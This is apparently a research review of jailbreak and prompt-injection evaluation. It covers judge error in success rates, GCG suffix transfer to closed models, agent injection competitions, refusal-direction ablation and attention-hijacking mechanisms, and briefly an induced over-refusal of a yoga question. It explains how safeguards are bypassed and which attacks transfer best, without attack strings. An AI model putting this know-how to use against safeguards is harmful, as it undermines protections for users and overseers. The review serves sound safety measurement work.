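Some evaluators use several judges. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, uses a panel of model judges with a separate marking guide for each prompt. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. The three judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same ones, and their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

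### How a search collects the judge's errors

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries. The judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which would be good performance by the standards above. If q is the probability of a harmful reply, t the share of harmful replies the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, then the share of flagged replies that are really harmful is

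tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

Here, only about one in twelve flagged responses is a real success (0.0009 / 0.01089), so an attacker who keeps sampling until the judge flags something will mostly collect false positives.

| Replies sampled per request | Chance that the judge flags at least one | Chance that at least one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 67% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

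A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt has the same problem. If 100 prompts all deserve a 2 out of 10, and a judge's scores are typically off by about one point in either direction, the highest-scoring one will get about 4.5 on average. An evolutionary program would make that prompt a parent of the next generation, although it is no better than the other 99.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in a real attack called Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had judged safe. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged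 replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Attempts, requests and the best of fifty

Even with a perfect judge, one attack can have several success rates, depending on whether requests or attempts are counted. For example, two attacks might each be tried 50 times on each of 100 requests. Attack A works on 50 of the requests, but in only 2 of the 50 attempts on each, so its success rate is 50% per request and 2% per attempt. Attack B works on 20 requests, in 40 of the 50 attempts on each, which gives it a lower rate per request (20%) but a higher rate per attempt (16%).

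| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 800 (16%) |
| Requests broken within 5 attempts | About 10% | 20% |
| Requests broken within 50 attempts | 50% | 20% |

Attack A has a success rate of 2% or 50%, depending on the measure. Attack B is better for someone who can make only a few attempts before the provider closes the account, and A is better for someone with plenty of time. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so neither A nor B would qualify.

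Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that mixed two of these measures. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. Their method sampled 392 replies to each request under 49 settings and counted only the highest-scoring one, while GCG got a single reply. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate per reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose because settings with more randomness gave more requests a small chance of succeeding.

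They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar budget, though with a different judge. The rate without a jailbreak was high partly because many of the requests were mild. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Sampling 50 replies per request would also have given the judge more chances to count a failure as a success by mistake.

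Newer trackers report their attack budgets more openly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan found that prompt injections compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have worked about 17% of the time.

### Are jailbroken answers any good?

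A reply can comply fully and still be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss by using questions with known answers. Its researchers had a system prompt make Llama 3.1 70B refuse questions from existing tests, including school mathematics problems, then jailbroke the model and marked its answers. The tax is

(accuracy without the refusals − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without the refusals

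The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when it is jailbroken, counting only attempts in which the jailbreak worked. If a model normally gets 90% of the problems right and gets 72% right when jailbroken, the tax is 20%, however often the jailbreak fails.

Strong models seem to lose little capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Averaged over the jailbreaks, a model's accuracy fell to about the normal level of a model one or two tiers below it. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking still beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark. Many of the jailbreaks put the request into a cipher, and accuracy fell much more steeply once a model could no longer decode it. The average probably overstates the loss in accuracy an attacker would face, because an attacker can choose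 a jailbreak that does little damage. But benchmark questions may be a poor guide to long tasks, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

### Comparing rates across papers

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity and both do so accurately. The same judge isn't enough to guarantee this. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

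tα + f(1 − α)

with t and f as before. Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives a reported rate of 46%. On the second the figures are 90% and 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on it.

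This is a strong argument against reading much into small differences, but large ones can remain when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues compared GCG with refusal-direction ablation, an attack that alters the model's internal workings to remove its tendency to refuse. Ablation scored far higher under all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points on Llama 3. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples of failure, since no success rate is needed to prove that a weakness exists once one example is confirmed.

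### Whether an attack works and how much it matters

An attack that always works may still give the attacker nothing new. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, with two for severity and two for likelihood.

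| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by an expert | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

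None of the four scores is a success rate. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the final rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic can score 0 for capability gain even if it never fails, because criminals already sell that service. A jailbreak that badly reduces a model's accuracy should score below 3, since it doesn't give the attacker what an unguarded model would.

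The baseline changes as other tools improve, so a score from 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2028. The framework covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it during the comment period, which Kumari reports in *Explained* will run until 21 December.

### What to check before accepting a figure

The first things to check are what the percentage counts and how many tries each request got, including tries the search discarded. A high rate after 50 tries means little unless the researchers also sent the unmodified requests 50 times. Reading some of the requests also helps show whether answering them would do any harm.

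A paper that reports a success rate should name the judge, its version and its cut-off for counting a success, and give the judge's error rates for the attack and model tested. Showing that the judge agrees with people on ordinary text isn't enough. The most useful check is to label a sample of the claimed successes by hand, preferably with a few of the failures. A comparison between attacks is more convincing if it holds under a second judge.

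Success rates are also imprecise when they are measured on few requests. Jia and colleagues' 54% success rate for GCG on Llama 2 is based on 50 requests, so even if every response was judged correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 67%.

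## Do attacks found on one model work on others?

An attack can transfer to a new request on the same model, to a model from another developer, or to a newer or older version of the same model. If attacks transfer between requests, an attacker can use the result of one search for many requests. If they transfer between developers, an attacker can search on an open model and use the result on a closed one. If they transfer between versions, a prompt can remain useful after an update.

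### GCG's suffixes on closed models

In the best-known test of transfer between developers' models, Zou and colleagues (2023) optimised GCG suffixes on open models and tried them on five closed ones. Two suffixes came from searches on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third came from a search that also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The searches used 25 harmful requests and the test used 388 others, so each success required transfer to a new request as well as a new model. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack worked.

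| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
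| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Trying the suffixes one after another helped on every target, because different suffixes worked on different requests. Joining them into one long string raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

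The combined attack worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 but on only about 8 of the 388 to Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which may have made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target. Zou and colleagues also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface lowered the attack's success rate there.

The closed models' scores are hard to compare because GPT and Claude gave one reply to each prompt, while PaLM 2 gave eight, any of which could count as a success. The last row therefore allows up to 32 replies per request for PaLM 2 and up to four for the others. For the combined attack, the paper's text reports higher figures than its table, 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4. Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have raised the success rate on Claude Instant a great deal, but the comparison uses only three suffixes in total, so one unusually effective suffix could account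 for the difference.

Searching longer on the source models didn't always make attacks transfer better. In the run that included Guanaco, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the 500 rounds and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the search had begun to overfit to quirks of the source models. An attacker who tracked only the source loss would therefore run the search for too long.

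One of the researchers reworded by hand each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of the reworded requests then worked.

Newer models have since replaced all five targets, and Zou and colleagues warned the developers before publishing. The table shows that a suffix found on a small open model could jailbreak a closed model from another company in 2023, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen now.

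### Later results for suffixes

Later work suggests that attacks transfer less reliably. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, describe direct transfer between models as limited. They cite a 2024 finding by Meade and colleagues that transferred suffixes work less well on models trained on human preferences (people's choices between alternative replies) than on models fine-tuned without them. Preference training doesn't give complete protection, since transferred suffixes have worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained this way. Schaeffer and colleagues, also in 2024, had little success in transferring optimised image jailbreaks between models that accept pictures. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that attacks found by discrete optimisation methods such as GCG do not transfer easily to new models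 or settings.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to optimise suffixes on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, then tested each model's suffixes on the other. The suffixes transferred better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. Llama was the harder model to break, so the result may reflect Qwen's vulnerability as much as the quality of the suffixes optimised on Llama.

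Even a suffix that fails on the target model can be a useful starting point for a new search. Liu, Xie and colleagues first searched on one model for a suffix that made an opening word such as "Sure" more likely. They then continued the search from that suffix on a second model, using a target phrase specific to each request. Every run had 500 rounds in total, including those on the first model. The table gives success rates on test requests when the second model was Llama 2.

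| Where the first stage ran | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| No first stage, ordinary GCG | 19.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 25.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 28.9% |
| Starling-LM | 29.6% |
| Llama 2 itself | 39.0% |

Starting points found on another model gave about a third to a half of the benefit of those found on Llama 2 itself, even when the two models divided text into tokens differently. The benefit was less consistent on easier targets. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 84.4% of requests to Mistral, and two of the three starting points from other models lowered that figure. The second stage needs the target's gradients, so this method saves time on open models but doesn't help against closed ones.

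### Prompts in ordinary language

PAIR and TAP write prompts in ordinary English, and Ball and colleagues cite PAIR as evidence that jailbreaks often transfer between models with different designs and training data. Success rates still vary widely between target models. Gautam and colleagues' prompts succeeded in most attempts against GPT-4.1 mini but hardly any against GPT-5.2, a spread about as wide as GCG's in 2023.

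Public competitions in which people write the attacks provide much larger samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical assistant with access to other patients' records. The agents ran on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

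The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. For most of the 19, these figures don't measure transfer alone, because the collection included attacks that had already worked on the same model. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which is clearer evidence of transfer because neither model had been in the competition.

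Attacks also transferred especially well between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The target's capability mattered less. For example, the organisers rated o3-mini and o4-mini as similarly capable, but the two differed substantially in how well they resisted attack.

### Robust models as sources

The prompt-injection competition of late 2025, from which OpenAI took scenarios to test GPT-Red, shows most clearly how the choice of source model affects transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

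Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 successful attacks once on all 13 models and two others. Three models and a variant of one of them can't read images, so the researchers ran slightly fewer attacks on them. The table shows how the results depended on which model an attack had first worked on.

| Source of the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not transfer | 44–81% |
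| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break in the competition, and the attacks that broke it also worked on many other models. Attacks that worked on Qwen, one of the easier targets, almost never worked on the strongest models. The earlier competition had the same pattern, and its organisers suggest using an attack's transfer rate as a rough measure of its strength.

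Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. Suppose testers try the same 100 prompts on two assistants that must never say "banana". Forty prompts work on the weaker assistant, ten on the stronger one, and eight on both. Of the prompts that broke the stronger assistant, 80% also break the weaker one (8 of 10). In the opposite direction, the rate is 20% (8 of 40). The same eight prompts account for both figures, so a lopsided result doesn't prove that attacks on strong models work differently.

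Dziemian and colleagues believe that they do, and that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The better evidence for this is that attacks found on Opus generally did better than attacks found on Qwen against the same third model. But contestants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the competition's two main rounds, and every model may have been easiest to break in those scenarios. Attacks on weaker models came from a wider range of scenarios, including harder ones. Comparing attacks found on different models within each scenario would remove this problem.

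The sample from Opus is also small, at 44 attacks, so a success rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and more if several attacks came from the same scenario. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer rates.

Chance, however, can make measured transfer rates too low. Many attacks did not work again when repeated on the model they had originally succeeded against, though the success rate on the Claude and GPT models was at least 50%. An attack that works 60% of the time on its source and 45% of the time on a target is three quarters as effective on the target, but a single run there would fail 55% of the time. An attacker who can try more than once would succeed more often than these transfer rates.

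The average success rate for each target can also overstate transfer, because the collection included attacks found on that same target. On Opus 4.5, 2.5% of all attacks succeeded, or about 67. At least 22 of those must have come from the 44 that had already broken Opus, so at most 45 of the 2,635 attacks from other models succeeded, or about 1.7%.

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. The set is useful for testing open models, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer from open models to closed ones, because it excludes any attack that worked on a closed model. About 1% of all the Qwen attacks in the full collection worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model.

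### From one request to another

Attacks transfer more readily between requests on the same model than to a stronger model. GCG's universal suffix for Llama 2, for example, worked on most new requests, as it was optimised to do. Ball and colleagues tested the harder case of suffixes optimised for a single request. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. A language model judged the replies, and in a check it agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time.

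Transfer was common on Qwen and much rarer on Llama 3.2, with Vicuna and Llama 2 in between. It was also uneven within each model, as some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others, so a tester who tries each suffix only on its original request will discard some useful ones.

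People also write attacks that can be reused for different tasks. In the spring 2025 competition, one contestant wrote a template with a blank for the attacker's task. The organisers tried it across their scenarios without further search, and it worked in 58% of them on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from other developers, it worked in 33%. Davies and colleagues' attacks on safeguard classifiers also transferred to requests that the search had not used.

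Dziemian and colleagues looked for such templates by grouping successful attacks with nearly the same wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The template can therefore work in many scenarios, but its success rate can't be calculated from this group because it includes only successes. The same person may have failed many times with the same template.

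### Newer and older versions

In the evidence so far, attacks work better on older versions of a model than on newer ones. OpenAI's researchers collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on several GPT models that had not been targets in that training, including earlier ones up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often.

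In the test with nine frozen defenders, GPT-Red's attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the other eight. GPT-Red could query each defender and did not need an attack that worked on all nine, whereas Zou and colleagues' search rewarded suffixes that worked on several models at once. A transfer rate therefore depends on the search's objective as well as on the two models.

Google's models provide an independent comparison between versions. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Some of the difference arises because the collection included attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it had at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, the remaining attacks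 would have succeeded about 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer version was more resistant to these attacks.

How often attacks succeed may depend on whether a model reasons before answering, as well as on its version. On Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the variant that reasons first and 35% of the time against the variant that does not. The gap is small, and Kimi K2 was the only model tested both ways.

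Models in the same family often share weaknesses, but an attack that usually works on a small model may fail more often on a larger one. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised only on the smallest Vicuna model worked almost every time on larger Vicuna models, but the prompt injections optimised on a small Qwen3 model did much worse on the largest model in that family.

### Transfer to the models of 2026

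Attackers with limited access usually search on an open, older or weaker model and then try the attack on a closed, newer and stronger one, but attacks transfer least well in this direction. The competitions suggest that most such attempts fail against the best-defended models. Transfer in the opposite direction is a bigger worry for companies that build agents on cheaper models, since an attack that breaks one of the strongest models is likely to work on theirs too.

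Attacks written by people have the best transfer record on recent models. Suffixes transferred at high rates in 2023, but none of these studies tested suffixes and readable prompts from the same source on the same closed target. The suffix results come mostly from small open models and simple harmful requests, while the competition results come from agents with tools. The difference in transfer could come from the tasks as much as from the form of the attack.

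The most direct evidence for a model released in 2026 comes from GPT-5.6, which resisted all the human attacks from the late 2025 competition. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on several sets of attacks written by GPT-Red. On one set of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Only GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result shows how much training against a known kind of attack can help. It doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist attacks that first succeeded on an equally robust model from another company. In the competition data, attacks that succeeded on robust models transferred best, but the newest models in those data date from late 2025.

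## Why do some attacks transfer?

An explanation of transfer has to cover the failures as well as the successes. In 2023, GCG suffixes that got GPT-3.5 to comply with most harmful requests almost never worked on Claude 2. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which predict different patterns of transfer.

One explanation comes from research on images. Ball and colleagues trace it to Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust" features. These features help a model predict the right label on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can destroy or fake them. For example, a classifier might recognise cats partly by a faint texture that people don't notice. A second classifier trained on similar photographs would probably learn the same texture, and an attack that fakes it would fool both.

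Attacks may also transfer because different models represent inputs in similar ways. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If these representations are similar in two models, a prompt that misleads one may mislead the other. Models may also share weaknesses because one was trained on the other's replies, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. Finally, developers use similar methods to train models to refuse, so the same attack may stop many models from refusing.

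| Explanation | Where attacks should transfer |
|---|---|
| Shared brittle features | Between models trained on similar data, even if their safety training differs |
| Similar representations | Between models that treat the same inputs as alike, and more often the more similar they are |
| Training on another model's replies | Between the model that supplied the replies and the model that learned from them |
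| Common habits of refusal training | Between models that refuse in the same way, and mainly for attacks that work by preventing a refusal |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Training on similar data, or on another model's replies, may make two models' representations similar.

### The refusal direction

The refusal explanation became easier to test after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to measure refusal inside a model. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

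v = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

The result, v, is the refusal direction. It can come from any layer and from several token positions after the instruction, so the researchers computed a candidate for each combination and kept the one that best controlled refusals on separate prompts.

They then changed the models' activations directly. Removing the component along v from every activation sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding v made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. Both changes had these effects in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

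This supports the idea of common habits, but Arditi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each model. Two models can each have a refusal direction without the same prompt affecting both. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal (2026)* offers more direct evidence, reporting that models tend to agree on which prompts to refuse and that nearly all pairs of models have highly similar refusal features. Some agreement is to be expected because developers train models to refuse much the same things.

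Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals caused by a lack of ability. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports additional refusal features in four models, but removing a single direction still disabled their refusals. The refusal direction can therefore be a useful measure even if it is only part of the mechanism.

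### Measuring what a suffix does

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some GCG suffixes transfer better than others. Let a be the activation at the end of a request, and aₛ the activation when the request has a suffix. They defined three measures:

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − aₛ · v

orthogonal shift = ‖(aₛ − p(aₛ)) − (a − p(a))‖, where p(a) = (a · v / ‖v‖²) v

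The dot product a · v multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Refusal connectivity is high when a request without the suffix strongly activates refusal. The push is how much the suffix lowers that value. The function p keeps only the part of an activation that lies along v, and the orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to v.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an assistant must never say "blue". Requests it should refuse have an average activation of (4, 5), and ordinary requests have an average of (1, 1), so v = (3, 4). A question about the colour of a clear sky has the activation (5, 5), so its refusal connectivity is 5 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 35. Three suffixes change this activation in different ways.

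| Suffix | New activation | Value along v | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| B | (1, 8) | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| C | (−2, 4) | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Suffix A moves the activation directly away from refusal, B moves it sideways, and C does both. If refusal depends only on the activation's position along v, A and C should work equally well and B should fail. If sideways movement also matters, C should work best.

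### Which suffixes work on new requests?

Most of Ball and colleagues' data concern transfer between requests on the same model. They tested 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, which have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and got 990,000 results per model. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds that a suffix works. It allowed for some requests being easier to break, and some suffixes being stronger, than the three measures would predict.

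The table gives the coefficients from a regression that includes all three measures. The first four columns cover transfer between requests, and the last covers transfer between models.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
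| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. On Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. Push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. The effect of refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2 was too small to distinguish from chance.

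Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, a larger shift was associated with greater success on all four models. When they added push to the regression, the effect became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2, probably because suffixes with a large push also tend to have a large orthogonal shift.

The measures and their interactions explained 69% of the variation on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, they explained 35%, based on a much smaller sample of 9,900 results. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no effect was statistically significant, most likely because so few suffixes worked.

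If a model refuses by means of v, a suffix that stops it refusing will usually lower the activation along v, whatever the reason. The large effect of push in the regression is therefore better evidence of how a successful suffix works than of why a suffix found on one model also pushes a second model away from refusal.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes transfer better between requests with similar meanings, and found that they do, but only slightly. Semantic similarity explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, even when the researchers measured it with the model's own activations. A suffix optimised for one request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on an unrelated one.

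Two experiments tested whether changing these measures affects how often attacks succeed. In the first, Vicuna rephrased each request ten times. Attacks succeeded less often on versions with higher refusal connectivity, as predicted, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

In the second experiment, Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's loss and ran the search on 20 requests to Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, but the two strongest settings lowered them to about 400. A reward for orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. These results suggest that push and orthogonal shift both help cause transfer, though the gains are probably somewhat inflated because the best setting was chosen on the same requests used to measure its effect. The best success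 rates were below 3%, and both experiments covered only transfer between requests.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

A model uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traces how GCG suffixes use attention in Gemma 2. It also studies transfer between requests on one model. The important path runs from the suffix to the markers that a chat program puts between the user's message and the model's reply.

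The researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the markers in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly all of the attacks then failed, while blocking other paths from the suffix only occasionally had an effect. The researchers also paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request, and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked.

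To measure how strongly a suffix controls the markers, let y be everything that attention adds to the last marker in one layer, and u the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (u · y) / ‖y‖²

If y is (4, 2) and u is (3, 1), D is 14/20, or 0.7. The remaining 0.3 comes from all the other tokens, including the request itself. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. When a suffix has high dominance, the harmful request has little influence on the state from which the model begins its reply.

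Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's dominance in one of the later layers correlated at 0.55 with the share of requests on which the suffix worked. The relationship also held among only the attempts that the model refused, so dominance is not simply a by-product of success.

They then raised and lowered dominance. Rewarding it during the search raised the average share of requests that a suffix could break from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on a Llama model and from 35% to 39% on a Qwen model. To lower it, they reduced the 1% of attention contributions with the highest scores to a tenth of their size. The success rate of a set of existing GCG prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models, and scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points. This shows that dominance matters to existing suffixes, but the test didn't include suffixes optimised against this defence,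 so an attacker might still find others that work.

Dominance and suffix push may describe the same process at different stages, because a suffix that draws attention away from the request would also leave less in the activations to trigger a refusal. Neither measure explains why a second model's attention should respond to the same meaningless string.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested the representation explanation on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each combination.

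To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the 100 other prompts that each model placed closest to each one. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they share, divided by the number that appear in either model. If one model places prompts B, C and D nearest to prompt A, and another places C, D and E nearest, they share two links out of four, for a similarity of 0.5. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from directly affecting the measure.

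The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems to help attacks transfer but isn't necessary for it.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer as the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target model had a higher strength score on the source model than one that fails on the target. This probability can be high even if very few jailbreaks work on the target, as long as those few were the strongest on the source. They also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so their result can't explain why attacks transfer better one way than the other.

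A newer study, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed result. It compared how similarly pairs of models represented harmful prompts with how often GCG suffixes transferred between them. The correlation was 0.91 for pairs from the same family but −0.34 for pairs from different families, where suffixes tended to transfer slightly less often between more similar models. The correlation also changed sign with three other measures of similarity.

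The target's defences may matter more than its similarity to the source. In the same experiments, suffixes from other models worked 34% of the time on Mistral but only 1% to 6% on four other targets. Differences that large could easily hide a modest effect of similarity between families. Models in the same family also tend to share training data and safety training, so the correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that similar representations cause transfer.

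Wertheizer and colleagues tried to test whether attacks transfer because models represent harmful prompts similarly. They trained models to represent these prompts differently from another model, which lowered the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral from 36% to about 1%. But the rate also fell to about 0% when they left out the representation term and kept the rest of the training, including a part that strengthened refusals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the difference in representations stopped transfer. The version without the representation term refused many more borderline requests, so the term may have helped to limit needless refusals.

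### Why image jailbreaks fail to transfer

The representation explanation does better with attacks that bypass text. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start from two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

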